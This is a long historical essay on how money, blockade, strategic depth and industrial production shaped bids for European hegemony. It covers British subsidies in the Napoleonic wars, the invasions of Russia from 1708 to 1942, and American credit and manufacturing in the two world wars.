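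In 1797 Britain also suspended the Bank of England's duty to exchange its notes for gold, and years of inflation followed. Napoleon kept a metallic currency and paid for his wars largely with taxes, even though Britain had the better reputation with lenders. Bordo and White (1990), in *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars*, argued that credibility explains both policies. Investors expected Britain to return to gold and honour its bonds, so it could borrow a large part of the cost of the war at relatively low rates. Napoleon had inherited a ruined reputation, and loans would have been extremely expensive for him. Velde adds that Napoleon made up the difference with payments from the states he defeated. This method required continued victories, while Britain could go on borrowing after a defeat.

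### The Dutch and British as paymasters

The Dutch Republic paid for coalitions before Britain did. In the spring of 1672, as Louis XIV prepared to invade, the Dutch agreed to meet half the cost of 20,000 troops from Brandenburg. The elector of Brandenburg made peace with France the following year, then rejoined the war in 1674, again with Dutch money. By that time the Dutch were also paying the emperor and several smaller German princes. They could afford it because the province of Holland borrowed at about 4 per cent against taxes on a rich trading economy.

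Continental states also paid subsidies. From 1631 France paid Sweden 400,000 thalers a year, raised from continental taxes, to keep an army of 36,000 men fighting the Habsburgs in Germany. Subsidies therefore support Dehio's argument only where the money came from beyond the reach of the strongest land power.

After the Dutch leader William III became king of England in 1689, England and the Dutch Republic shared the cost of fighting Louis XIV. In the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14) they hired Danish, Prussian and Hessian regiments and jointly subsidised the duke of Savoy, who had left Louis's side. In 1706 London investors lent the emperor £250,000 for Prince Eugene's army in Italy, and that September the army drove the French from Turin. The war left the Dutch with so much debt that they never again financed a coalition on this scale.

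Britain's best-known subsidy of the mid-eighteenth century went to Frederick the Great of Prussia. From 1758 he received £670,000 a year for four years and promised not to make a separate peace. The arrangement shows what Britain stood to gain from such payments, even though France was not bidding for hegemony in the Seven Years' War. Troops and money that France sent to Germany could not defend Canada. But Frederick took more from occupied Saxony than he received from Britain. When Britain stopped paying in 1762, he survived because a new tsar took Russia out of the war.

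*Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution* counts four wars between Britain and France from 1688 to 1788, of which Britain won three. It lost the American war of 1775–83, the only one in which it had no major European ally. British credit was as good as ever, but France had no land war in Europe to pay for and could spend heavily on its fleet.

### What £66 million paid for

The historian John Sherwig made the standard count of British payments to allies between 1793 and 1815. A review of his book, *Guineas and Gunpowder* (2014), gives the total as £66 million, and Military History Now's *Of Blood and Treasure* (2023) gives a matching figure of more than £65 million, paid to around 30 allies. The £66 million was about 4 per cent of Britain's total spending on the wars, which Military History Now puts at £1.6 billion. Most of Britain's money went on its own navy and army and on interest.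 The British government's revenue in 1810 alone was £63 million, according to newspaper extracts in *Economy 1811*.

According to the review of Sherwig, Britain began the wars by hiring particular troops, as it had for most of the eighteenth century, and moved towards general support for allies who had run out of cash. At first it chose which allies to pay, and the money it gave Prussia in 1794 annoyed other potential allies. By 1805 it had something like a standard rate. That April, according to Isegoria's *Payments to allies amounted to 14 per cent of British government revenue* (2025), which quotes the biographer Andrew Roberts, Britain promised Russia £1.25 million for every 100,000 men it fielded, which works out at £12 10s a man.

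Britain's payments varied over the period. German princes and Prussia took much of the money in the first two years, Austria and Russia received subsidies in the coalitions of 1799 and 1805, and Portugal and Spain drew on Britain continuously from 1808. Britain paid most in the final years, when it was funding all the eastern powers at once as well as its allies in the peninsula. By then much of the aid came as weapons and clothing. In 1813 Britain shipped several hundred thousand muskets to the continent, when Prussia was calling up militiamen faster than it could arm them. Military History Now counts such supplies on top of the usual total of £65 million. If that is correct, the usual total understates the aid.

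### The treaty of Chaumont, man by man

On 1 March 1814, with their armies already in France, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia signed a set of treaties at Chaumont. According to the text in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, each power promised to keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons, and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised £5 million for the year, which the other three would divide equally.

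- Each ally's share: £5,000,000 ÷ 3 = about £1,667,000.
- Share per soldier: £1,667,000 ÷ 150,000 = about £11.

The same treaty allowed Britain, if it could not supply its own troops, to send hired foreign soldiers or pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each missing cavalryman. The treaty's model corps had five infantrymen for every cavalryman, so the average payment would be nearly £22. The subsidy per soldier was therefore about half what the allies had agreed to accept in place of one.

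Diplomats negotiated that price, and the full cost of a soldier was probably higher. British forces cost far more. A rough calculation from O'Brien's figures for the last years of the war gives about £70 or £80 a head for pay and food alone, although this average includes sailors and part-time militia as well as regular soldiers. Austrian and Russian conscripts were much cheaper, because their governments paid them little and often requisitioned food.

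At £11 a man, Britain paid only part of the cost of the armies of 1814. Austria, Russia and Prussia supplied the recruits, officers, horses and most of the upkeep, but they lacked money that foreigners would accept. Austria had devalued its paper currency by four-fifths in 1811, and Russian paper roubles had lost most of their value against silver. An army deep in France had to buy from people who had no use for either currency, so even a modest sum in sterling was worth more than its share of the total cost suggests.

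The negotiators at Chaumont also agreed how the payments would end. Britain would pay monthly instalments until the month of the peace treaty, then two more months to Austria and Prussia and four to Russia, to get the troops home. The peace came on 30 May. If the subsidy ran from January, Britain owed about £3.2 million under this formula, not £5 million.

### Blockade and the Continental System

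Napoleon could not invade Britain after his fleet's defeat at Trafalgar in 1805, so he attacked its trade. In November 1806, from Berlin, he declared the British Isles under blockade and banned British goods from all the territory he controlled, which began the Continental System. Britain, whose navy could stop ships at sea, responded by ordering neutral ships bound for French-controlled ports to call at British ports first and pay duties. Napoleon then declared that any ship that complied could be seized.

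The Continental System threatened the subsidies as well as the merchants. To pay an army in Austria, the Treasury normally bought bills of exchange, the written promises to pay that merchants used to settle accounts abroad. British exports to the continent produced a steady supply of these bills. Neal (2010), in *A tale of two revolutions*, argued that the System disrupted these traditional methods of financing war, as Napoleon had intended. When bills ran short, Britain had to send coin and bullion. The gold in British banks and in circulation fell from more than £40 million to around £3 million during the war against Napoleon, though contemporaries disagreed about how much of the loss was due to subsidies, trade or an excess of banknotes. By 1814 the government was employing the banker Nathan Rothschild to collect gold coins on the continent for Wellington's army.

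Its effect on British revenue was smaller. In June 1811, according to the extracts in *Economy 1811*, 60 million pounds of coffee lay in the London docks with no buyers, and the owners would have taken sixpence a pound, or £1.5 million in all. Manufactures were piling up too. Yet total revenue had risen from £58.6 million in 1809 to £63.1 million in 1810. Smugglers worked through Heligoland, Malta and the Baltic, South American markets opened up, and Napoleon himself sold licences to trade with the enemy. The slump of 1811 caused hardship in the British manufacturing districts, but the Treasury could still pay interest on the debt.

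Enforcing the System hurt Napoleon more than the System hurt Britain. British goods got through wherever he did not control the coast, so he kept taking over more coastline. A French army invaded Portugal in November 1807, almost entirely to enforce the System, after the Portuguese government hesitated to seize British property. French troops crossed Spain to get there, and in 1808 Napoleon put his brother Joseph on the Spanish throne, which set off the rising described earlier. He annexed the Papal States in 1809 and Holland in 1810, after another brother, King Louis, had tolerated smuggling there. That winter he annexed Germany's North Sea coast, including the duchy of Oldenburg, whose ruling family had married into the tsar's. At the end of 1810 Tsar Alexander opened Russian ports to neutral ships, and eighteen months later Napoleon invaded Russia. The System was one of several causes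 of that invasion, as he had other quarrels with Alexander, particularly over Poland.

A blockade's effect depended on what the blockaded power could get by land. Germany in 1914 imported perhaps a quarter of its food, and by the winter of 1916–17 the British blockade, together with the loss of farm labour and fertiliser to the war, had caused serious hunger in German cities. The German army still defeated Russia the next year. In 1939–41 the blockade hurt much less, because Germany could buy grain and oil from the Soviet Union and plunder the countries it occupied.

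### Did the money decide the wars?

The order of events in the main cases does not fit very well with French propagandists' claim that "Pitt's gold" was to blame for each new coalition. William Pitt the Younger was Britain's prime minister for most of the years from 1793 to 1806. If British money had caused the coalitions, states should have fought when Britain paid them and stayed at peace when it did not.

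| Ally | When the money was agreed | What the ally did |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1794 | Before the campaign, for about 62,000 men | Barely moved its army; made peace with France in April 1795 |
| Austria and Russia, 1805 | Before the campaign | Fought and lost at Austerlitz; Austria made peace the same month |
| Spain, 1808 | After the rising had begun | Fought until 1814 |
| Austria, 1809 | After it had gone to war | Fought, lost at Wagram and made peace in October |
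| Prussia, 1813 | June, three months after it declared war | Fought through to Paris |
| Austria, 1813 | October, two months after it declared war | Fought through to Paris |

In 1794 Prussia took British money while its government was more interested in Poland, and Pitt stopped the payments that autumn. Spain and Prussia later went to war before any subsidy treaty was in place, which makes it hard to argue that Britain bought their participation. Money may still have influenced their decisions, since by 1813 everyone knew that Britain paid its allies, and they may well have expected help.

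Withholding money could damage a coalition, however. Early in 1807, Russia was still fighting after the defeat of Austria and Prussia. It asked the British government for help in raising a £6 million loan in London, and the government refused. In July Tsar Alexander made peace with Napoleon and joined him against Britain. Russia's defeat at Friedland in June was the more immediate reason, but Alexander also complained bitterly that Britain had left him to fight alone.

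British money could not guarantee that an allied army would win. In 1805 an Austrian army surrendered to Napoleon at Ulm on 20 October, the day before Britain's naval victory at Trafalgar. That victory could not help the Austrians on the upper Danube, and six weeks later Napoleon beat Britain's two paid allies, Austria and Russia, at Austerlitz in Moravia. Britain's own armies could reach a coast by sea, but they were usually too small to hold it against the main French force. Callister's *Public Opinion, National Character, and Britain’s Failed Defence of the Netherlands, 1793-1795* examines an early case in which the British government did not commit enough resources to save the Dutch. The French overran the republic in the winter of 1794–95, and the Dutch, who had once financed coalitions against France, had to pay for a French army.

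The evidence therefore better supports the view that subsidies helped states already determined to fight than the view that they decided the wars. But naval power and credit also kept Britain itself in the fight. Between 1793 and 1814 every other great power made peace with France at least twice, while Britain stopped fighting for only fourteen months, in 1802–03. A government that Napoleon had beaten could turn to Britain for money and muskets the following year, so he could never treat any settlement on the continent as final. From 1807 to 1812 Britain's persistence produced a deadlock. Napoleon could not reach London, and Britain, despite its credit, had no ally with an army large enough to drive him out of Germany.

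## Why did the invasions of Russia fail?

Napoleon ended this deadlock himself when he crossed the river Niemen into Russia on 24 June 1812 with the largest army Europe had yet seen. By the end of the year he had lost most of it. Hitler invaded in June 1941 with about three million German troops, and in early 1943 the survivors of one of his armies surrendered at Stalingrad. Charles XII of Sweden had also invaded, in 1708–09. He was not a bidder for European hegemony, since he threatened Russia and the Baltic rather than all of Europe. But his campaign is a useful comparison because Russia beat him without a British subsidy or an active ally in the west.

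The common explanation for all three failures is strategic depth, which means having territory, population and industry far enough behind the front to keep fighting after losing battles and land. Napoleon marched about 900 km from the Niemen to Moscow. The same distance west from the Rhine at Strasbourg would have taken an invader across France to the Atlantic at Brest.

| | Charles XII, 1708–09 | Napoleon, 1812 | Hitler, 1941–43 |
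|---|---|---|---|
| Main force at the start | About 35,000, with some 12,000 more following from the Baltic | 301,000, out of about 640,000 who eventually took part | About 3 million Germans and more than half a million allied troops |
| Distance | Vistula to Poltava, about 1,100 km in a straight line | Niemen to Moscow, about 900 km | About 1,000 km to the approaches to Moscow; over 1,500 km to Stalingrad |
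| Supply | Local food and one large convoy | Depots, wagon trains and requisitions | Railways, then lorries and horse-drawn carts; local food |
| Losses by stage | The convoy and half its escort by October 1708; thousands dead of cold that winter; nearly all the rest in July 1709 | 105,000 by Smolensk; 198,000 by Moscow; nearly all the rest by December | 410,000 casualties by the end of August 1941; 743,000 by late November; about 250,000 men trapped at Stalingrad a year later |
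| Defender's choices | Retreat, burn supplies, attack the convoy | Retreat, fight at Smolensk and Borodino, give up Moscow, refuse to negotiate | Hold ground and counter-attack at enormous cost, raise new armies, move factories |
| Turning point | Lesnaya, then Poltava | The five weeks in Moscow | Moscow in December 1941, then Stalingrad |

By 1707 Charles had forced Denmark and Saxony out of the war, leaving Russia as his only enemy. Early that year Peter the Great decided not to fight a major battle in Poland. His cavalry fell back in front of the Swedes, burning grain and fodder. By September 1708 Charles was approaching Smolensk with a hungry army. General Lewenhaupt was bringing a convoy of food and ammunition from Riga, but Charles did not wait for him. He turned south towards Ukraine, where the Cossack leader Ivan Mazepa had promised to join him. Peter caught Lewenhaupt at Lesnaya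 in October, and Lewenhaupt reached Charles with about half his men and none of the wagons.

The Swedes had already lost their supplies when one of the coldest winters on record in Europe killed thousands of them. At Poltava the following July, Charles could put only about 16,500 men and four guns into battle against about 42,000 Russians, and three days later almost all that remained of his army surrendered. Charles had routed a Russian army much larger than his own at Narva in 1700, but Peter spent much of the next nine years rebuilding it while the Swedes were busy in Poland.

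### How distance wears down an invader

An invader's supplies shrink with distance because the animals or vehicles that carry them also consume them. Suppose a wagon carries 1,500 kg, about the load of Napoleon's heavier supply wagons, and its four horses eat 40 kg of fodder a day between them. It travels 25 km a day, and the fodder for the journey out and back comes out of the load:

Load delivered (kg) = 1,500 − 40 × (2 × distance in km ÷ 25)

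At 100 km the wagon delivers 1,180 kg, at 300 km it delivers 540 kg, and at about 470 km it delivers nothing. Smolensk was about 525 km from the Niemen. Armies got further because horses could graze in summer and Napoleon set up depots along the road. But grazing took time, and horses doing heavy work on grass alone soon weakened. Each trip also took longer as the army advanced, so it needed more wagons to deliver the same amount each day.

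The invader also has to guard a longer road and a wider front as he advances. According to the muster rolls in Foord's *Napoleon's Russian Campaign of 1812* (1914), the five corps that Napoleon used on his flanks, towards Riga, around Polotsk and in Volhynia, started with about 146,000 men. That was nearly half as many as he led towards Moscow. The Germans faced a similar problem in 1941. Their front roughly doubled in length between June and the winter, because the land broadens east of Poland.

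Meanwhile the defender retreats towards its own depots and recruits. Foord's tables give the two main Russian armies about 174,000 men at the start, far fewer than Napoleon had. When they stopped to fight at Borodino in September, the two sides were roughly equal in size. The Russians had given up several provinces to gain eleven weeks, during which Napoleon's army shrank much faster than theirs.

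### Did winter beat Napoleon?

In *Marches (continued)*, a chapter of *On War* reprinted in 2023, the Prussian theorist Clausewitz used French reports of troop strength to track the size of the main French army from the Niemen to Moscow. He had served on the Russian side in 1812. His figures leave out 13,500 men whom Napoleon detached at Smolensk.

| Date | Place | Men lost so far | Share of the original 301,000 |
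|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Smolensk | 105,000 | 35% |
| 7 September | Borodino | 144,000 | 48% |
| Mid-September | Moscow | 198,000 | 66% |

Napoleon's main army had therefore lost two-thirds of its men before his first night in Moscow, and the weather until then had been mostly hot. These losses include sick men and stragglers, some of whom later returned. Foord counted 37,100 absentees who rejoined across the whole invading force. Even if all of them belonged to the main army, it would still have lost about 161,000 men, or 53 per cent, by the time it reached Moscow.

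Roughly three-quarters of Napoleon's original main army, setting aside the men detached at Smolensk, had gone before winter properly began. A light snow fell in Moscow in mid-October but melted, and the first heavy snow came in early November, when the retreating army had just passed Vyazma. About 100,000 men, including reinforcements who had arrived during the occupation, had left Moscow on 19 October, and perhaps 60,000 were still in the ranks at Vyazma.

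Combat accounts for perhaps a third of the 198,000 losses. Clausewitz put French losses in action at no more than 10,000 up to Smolensk. Napoleon then lost thousands more men in the fighting around Smolensk and 30,000 to 40,000 at Borodino. Clausewitz blamed the non-combat losses on the huge mass of troops on a single road, the shortage of food, and an enemy who kept retreating without breaking up. The march was not especially fast, averaging about 11 km a day, including halts of about two weeks at Vilna and eleven days at Vitebsk.

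Disease was probably the largest single killer. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* cites a rough estimate of about 41,000 deaths in the campaign from combat and 200,000 from infections such as typhus and dysentery. *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* reports that up to a third of the soldiers examined from a December 1812 burial at Vilna had DNA in their remains from the bacteria that cause typhus and trench fever, both carried by lice. These men had survived until the last weeks of the retreat, so the graves cannot show how many others had died of disease in the summer.

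The cold did destroy much of what was left. Foord dates the most intense frost from 3 December, after the army had crossed the Berezina. The temperature fell to about −25°C on 5 December and −32°C two days later. The fate of General Loison's division helps to separate the effect of the cold from that of the long march, because its roughly 13,000 young French and German recruits had never been to Moscow. The division marched out from Vilna to cover the retreat, and within a few days it had fewer than 3,000 men in the ranks. Nobody knows how many of the others died and how many left. By contrast, a Russian general reported hardly any fatal frostbite among the veterans following the French. These veterans marched on foot and took careful precautions against the cold.

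Winter also stopped Napoleon from rebuilding. Vilna held about four million rations of bread and flour, 27,000 spare muskets and 30,000 pairs of boots. With milder weather and a slower pursuit, some of the survivors might have re-formed there. Instead, the French stayed only a couple of days and left nearly 20,000 helpless men behind. The Russians also suffered badly. Clausewitz wrote that their main army began the pursuit with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, though few of the losses came in combat. But Russia could replace its men more easily.

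### Planning, horses and diplomacy

Distance and disease would have weakened any large army that marched to Moscow, but Napoleon could still have won if Alexander had made peace once the French arrived. The historian Dominic Lieven argued in *War and Peace* (2012), a lecture based on his book *Russia Against Napoleon*, that Russia won above all because its government had a more realistic strategy, suited to Russian strengths and French weaknesses. Salon's review of the book (2010) noted that the Russians had stored six months' worth of food at strategic points. Alexander was also planning his counter-offensive before Borodino, according to the Kirk Center's review, *Russia Against Napoleon*.

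Foord was less impressed. He described slow preparations, divided advice and months of labour spent on a fortified camp at Drissa that protected nothing. The Russian armies often retreated because their commanders felt too weak to fight, and many Russians hated giving up ground. The two accounts are partly compatible. The detailed plans worked badly, but the government had prepared for a long defensive war, and Alexander held to his decisions not to risk his whole army near the frontier and not to negotiate after losing Moscow.

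Russian diplomacy brought more troops into the campaign. In the spring of 1812 Russia made peace with the Ottoman Empire and an alliance with Sweden, which freed its armies on the Danube (about 45,000 men, by Foord's estimate) and in Finland (about 16,500). Many of these troops later fought on Napoleon's line of retreat, and the Danube army helped block his way at the Berezina. Napoleon's unwilling allies Austria and Prussia promptly told Russia about the troops they had promised him. Austria also promised Russia that only its auxiliary corps would attack.

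Lieven called the horse perhaps the most decisive factor in Napoleon's defeat, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Russia Against Napoleon* (2010). Russian light cavalry kept the retreating French from finding food or resting. Napoleon lost more than 200,000 trained horses in Russia, and Foord, writing a century before Lieven, thought this did even more than the shortage of trained men to ruin his chances in 1813. Russia had large herds on its southern and eastern steppes, which the French never reached. These herds were part of Dehio's outside reserve, though they are easy to overlook beside land and manpower.

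The depth of Russian territory cannot explain how the Russians reached Paris, because they were the ones with long supply lines once they crossed their own frontier. Alexander overruled generals who wanted to stop the war early, and his government conscripted more than 650,000 men between 1812 and 1814, according to a review at Miskin Hill. More than half a million Russians served in Germany and France in 1813–14, according to HistoryNet, which calls their supply the most impressive logistical feat of the era. The London Review of Books' *Russia against Napoleon* praises Lieven for giving these campaigns as much attention as the one of 1812.

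Russia had help in defeating Napoleon. In December 1812 the Prussian general Yorck took some 17,000 men out of Napoleon's army by declaring them neutral. Prussia and then Austria joined the war against Napoleon the next year, and British subsidies helped equip all three countries. Foord thought that the rising in Germany was perhaps the chief cause of Napoleon's defeat in 1813, but that Russia had made the rising possible.

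### Why the German plan failed in 1941

Hitler's planners knew what had happened to Napoleon and thought that railways and engines would prevent the same failure. But most German infantry divisions still walked, and the invasion force used more than 600,000 horses. Eduard Wagner, the German army's quartermaster-general, estimated that lorries could supply the advance for about 500 km. After that the armies would have to pause while engineers brought the railways forward and converted the wider Soviet track to the German gauge. The plan therefore depended on destroying the Red Army in the western borderlands within weeks.

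The military historian Martin van Creveld showed in *Supplying War* (1977) that transport was already in trouble in July, because dust and bad roads had put about a quarter of the long-distance lorries out of action within three weeks. David Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009), argued that the plan had failed by the end of August, because the tank divisions had worn themselves down in large victories that did not end Soviet resistance, and Germany had not prepared for a long war. By late November, before the worst cold arrived, the German army had suffered about 743,000 casualties in the east, nearly a quarter of its average strength there. The frost then immobilised vehicles and crippled men who had no winter clothing. They lacked it partly because the overloaded railways had brought up fuel and ammunition first.

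Poor logistics hurt the Germans more because the Red Army kept fighting. Peter had set out to trade land for time, but Stalin ordered his armies to hold and counter-attack. As a result, they suffered about 760,000 casualties around Smolensk that summer. He also delayed the retreat from Kiev until the Germans had surrounded more than half a million men. The country's depth let him survive these mistakes and hid the size of his reserves from the Germans. In August General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Many of the new divisions were short of training and weapons, but they forced the Germans to keep fighting new battles. Whatever the chances of taking Moscow that autumn, Soviet forces drove the Germans back from it in December.

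The Germans attacked again in 1942, this time only in the south. As the front stretched towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus, they had to give long sections of it to Romanian, Italian and Hungarian armies, which had fewer anti-tank guns than the Germans did. In November more than a million Soviet troops attacked, broke through the Romanians on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded the German Sixth Army.

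### Moving the factories

By November 1941 the Germans had overrun territory that before the war had held about 40 per cent of the Soviet Union's population and produced 63 per cent of its coal and 58 per cent of its steel. Most states could not have kept fighting after such losses. But two days after the invasion began, the Soviet government had set up a council to move people and industry east. Soviet officials later counted 1,523 industrial enterprises moved between July and November: 667 to the Urals, 322 to Siberia, 308 to Kazakhstan and Central Asia, and 226 to the Volga region.

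The tank works at Kharkov, for example, sent out its last trains in October, just before the Germans took the city. The workers reassembled the machinery in a railway-wagon factory at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, and in December they completed their first 25 T-34 tanks. The Urals were beyond the practical reach of German bombers. They also had power, metal and factory buildings, because the government had been developing the region since around 1930, partly with war in mind.

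| Output | Soviet Union, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 | Soviet Union, 1942 | Germany, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 18.3 | 17.9 | 8.1 | About 29 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,400 | About 6,200 |
| Aircraft | 10,600 | 15,700 | 25,400 | About 15,400 |

The evacuation of factories to the east was chaotic, and industrial output fell by more than half between June and November 1941. Yet in 1942, with less than a third of Germany's steel, the Soviet Union built about four times as many tanks, and did so before most American Lend-Lease aid arrived. The evacuation was only partly responsible, since factories at Gorky and Stalingrad that had not been moved also built large numbers of tanks. The government also put nearly all its metal and labour into weapons and cut civilian supplies so far that people starved in towns far from the front. The eastern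 territory gave the factories somewhere safe to go, but moving and running them required a government that could still make people obey.

### When distance did not save Russia

Foreign troops had held Moscow before Napoleon did. In 1610, after years of civil war and disputed claims to the throne, a group of Russian nobles deposed the tsar, offered the crown to a Polish prince and let a Polish garrison into the city. The Poles did not have to fight their way through a hostile country, because hardly any government was left to organise resistance. They held the Kremlin until late 1612, when hunger forced them out. The army that besieged them had gathered at Nizhny Novgorod, about 400 km further east, so the unoccupied interior still helped the Russians recover.

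Russia's size worked against it in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Britain and France landed in the Crimea, supplied their armies by sea and took the naval base of Sevastopol after an eleven-month siege, without ever trying to march inland. No railway ran south from Moscow to the Crimea, so Russian reinforcements walked for weeks and carts brought their ammunition over bad roads. Russia also had to keep large forces on the Baltic and the Austrian frontier in case of further attacks. It accepted defeat in 1856, although its enemies had occupied very little of its territory.

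The collapse of 1917–18 is the most important exception. In 1915 the Germans drove the Russians back several hundred kilometres, out of Poland and Lithuania. Much as in 1812, the retreat preserved the Russian army, which inflicted a huge defeat on Austria-Hungary in the summer of 1916. In early 1917 the front was still hundreds of kilometres from Petrograd, the capital. The government failed before the army did. Food shortages, inflation and anger at the tsar's conduct of the war led to strikes and mutiny, and Nicholas II abdicated in March. Army discipline broke down over the following months, and the Bolsheviks, who had promised peace, took power in November.

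When negotiations stalled in February 1918, the Germans resumed their advance and met almost no resistance. General Max Hoffmann, their chief of staff in the east, wrote in his diary that small parties of infantry rode by train from one station to the next, arresting Bolsheviks as they went. Within two weeks the Bolsheviks signed the treaty of Brest-Litovsk. Russia had nearly as much land behind the front as Alexander had in 1812, but the government had no reliable army to make use of it.

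Hitler probably had Russia's collapse in 1917 in mind when he invaded in 1941. He reportedly told his generals that they only had to kick in the door and the whole rotten structure would come down. Stalin's police terror and the German occupation both help explain why the Soviet state survived. The invaders murdered civilians, seized food and let more than two million Soviet prisoners die by early 1942, so even soldiers who disliked Stalin had good reason not to surrender.

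Germany's defeat in 1918 also shows that a bid for hegemony could fail even after one of Europe's two flanking powers had dropped out. After Russia left the war, Germany increased its force in the west from about 150 divisions to more than 190, attacked in March and still lost by November. But the western powers might not have won without Russia from the beginning. For three years the Russians had occupied a large part of the German army and most of Austria-Hungary's, and even after Russia left the war, Germany kept around a million men in the east to control what it had taken.

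There is no clean test of whether Russia could have won alone. More than 200,000 of Napoleon's troops were fighting in Spain and Portugal while he marched on Moscow. The Soviet Union came closer to fighting alone in 1941 and 1942, when it faced most of the German army while Britain and the United States had no large front on the European mainland. It stopped two German offensives in those years, but at the end of 1942 the front was still about 1,500 km from Berlin.

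## How much did American production decide the two world wars?

At the end of 1942, when the Soviet army still had those 1,500 km to cover, the United States had been at war for a year and was making more munitions than Germany and Britain combined, but few of them had reached the Soviet Union. American help built up slowly in the First World War too. The Allies bought American goods on credit from 1915, but three-quarters of the American soldiers who crossed the Atlantic did so in the last six months of the war.

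### Buying on credit, 1914–17

In 1914 the United States still owed Europe $4.5–5 billion, about twice what it had invested abroad, according to American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution*. Within two years the Allies depended on the United States. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance Great Britain and Ireland* reports that British imports from the United States rose from £139 million in 1914 to £292 million in 1916, while exports there stayed at about £65 million. Britain also covered much of what France, Russia and Italy bought. It paid by shipping gold, selling American shares and bonds that British investors owned, and borrowing. The New York bank J.P. Morgan & Co., the purchasing agent for Britain and France, helped float a $500 million loan for them in 1915, but it found few buyers.

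In the autumn of 1916 the economist John Maynard Keynes, then at the British Treasury, estimated how fast Britain's need to borrow was growing. According to his figures, quoted in Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, Britain had spent $1 billion in America from May to September, and loans had covered two-fifths of it. He expected it to spend $1.5 billion from October to March, with loans covering five-sixths.

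- May to September 1916: $1 billion × 2/5 ÷ 5 months = $80 million of borrowing a month.
- October 1916 to March 1917: $1.5 billion × 5/6 ÷ 6 months = about $208 million a month.

Morgan's planned to raise part of this by selling short-term British Treasury bills to American banks. Dominion's *Morgans' and British Securities* (1916) reported that on 28 November the Federal Reserve Board, which oversaw the American central banking system, warned American banks against buying foreign Treasury notes. According to 1914-1918-online's *The House of Morgan during World War I*, President Woodrow Wilson had pressed for the warning, hoping that a shortage of money would make the Allies accept his mediation. A week later the chancellor, Reginald McKenna, told the House of Commons that he had dropped the plan. Another member asked him whether he knew how much the withdrawal had injured British credit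 (Hansard, 1916). By the spring Britain's overdraft at Morgan's was nearly $400 million.

Historians disagree about how close the Allies were to running out of money. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Adam Tooze's *The Deluge* (2014) reports his view that they were only months from bankruptcy and would have had to accept a compromise peace on Wilson's terms. In the more cautious account of British war finance in 1914-1918-online, France could not go on, but Britain might have managed to pay its own bills, though it could not have kept paying its allies' bills as well for much longer.

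Later lending fits the cautious version better. In *Essays in persuasion*, Keynes calculated that after April 1917 Britain borrowed £850 million from the United States and lent its allies £750 million. In effect, most of the borrowed money kept those allies supplied. Without American credit, Britain could have cut its orders, let the pound fall and seized the American securities its citizens still held. This would have meant fewer shells and less food in 1917, and perhaps a weaker French or Italian army, but probably not immediate defeat. It might still have ended the war by persuading the British government to negotiate. Larsen (2021) describes how rival factions in the government were already fighting over whether to seek a negotiated peace.

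The Allies never had to find out whether they could keep fighting without American loans. On 9 March 1917, according to a newspaper cable headed *Misunderstood*, the Federal Reserve Board announced that bankers had misunderstood its warning about foreign investments and that it now endorsed them. Germany's submarine campaign brought the United States into the war four weeks later.

### Loans, ships and soldiers, 1917–18

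Government money came first. *War borrowing* reports that the First Liberty Loan act of April 1917 set aside $3 billion for credits to the Allies. By the armistice the United States had lent more than $7 billion, fourteen times the 1915 loan. The Allies spent most of it on American goods, including wheat, meat, cotton, copper, oil and explosives.

Those goods still had to cross the Atlantic. The first six American destroyers reached Ireland in May 1917, and about thirty were working from there by late summer. They helped the Royal Navy extend the convoy system, which reduced losses to submarines, although Britain supplied most of the escorts. Herbert Hoover, who ran the American Food Administration, persuaded households to eat less wheat and meat. By his own count, the United States sent the Allies about 140 million bushels of wheat from the 1917 harvest, although normal consumption would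 have left only about 20 million to spare.

Soldiers were the last American contribution to arrive. *The War with Germany* (Ayres 1919), the American army's official statistical summary, counts 194,000 men shipped to France by the end of 1917. About 2,200 Americans took part in the defence when the Germans attacked on the Somme on 21 March 1918, and about 500 fought in the next battle, on the Lys in April. British and French troops therefore stopped the first two German offensives almost alone. Some 27,500 Americans fought in the third, which reached the Marne at the end of May, and they helped to block the road to Paris at Château-Thierry. In mid-July, 85,000 Americans fought against the last German attack.

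After that, American troops arrived faster than anyone had planned. More than 300,000 sailed in July alone. On 1 April the Germans had 324,000 more riflemen on the western front than the Allies. The Allies drew level in June, and by 1 November they led by more than 600,000. British and French strength had fallen since the spring, so Ayres credited the whole increase to the Americans. About 1.2 million of them fought in the Meuse–Argonne offensive that autumn.

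The prospect of these troops affected the war before they arrived. Brands argued in *The Eurasian Century, Part II* that American entry made Germany stake everything on attacking in the west in 1918, when it might have consolidated its conquests in the east. If so, the Americans helped to cause Germany's offensives as well as its subsequent defeat.

American factories did much less to arm the troops. Of the 2,698 aircraft that American squadrons received at the front, 667 came from the United States and most of the rest from France. French factories also supplied most of the army's field guns. British ships carried 49 per cent of the men who crossed the Atlantic, and American ships 45 per cent. In this war the outside reserve consisted of credit, food, raw materials and finally men, who depended on British ships and French factories for much of their transport and weapons. Without the men,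 Britain and France might have held on through the summer of 1918, but it is hard to see them winning that year.

### Converting a civilian economy, 1940–44

In May 1940, with German tanks in France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories had delivered only a few thousand in 1939. The country had idle plants and millions of unemployed workers, but few machines for making weapons. Over the next two years the government paid for hundreds of new factories and hired private companies to run them. It halted civilian car production in February 1942. By mid-1943 it was allocating steel, copper and aluminium among weapons programmes, because the armed services had ordered more than industry could make.

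Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long American war production took to build up. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the plant completed its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and reached a rate of about one an hour in early 1944. According to the economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, barely 5 per cent of US real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the country had completed only one in twelve of its wartime aircraft.

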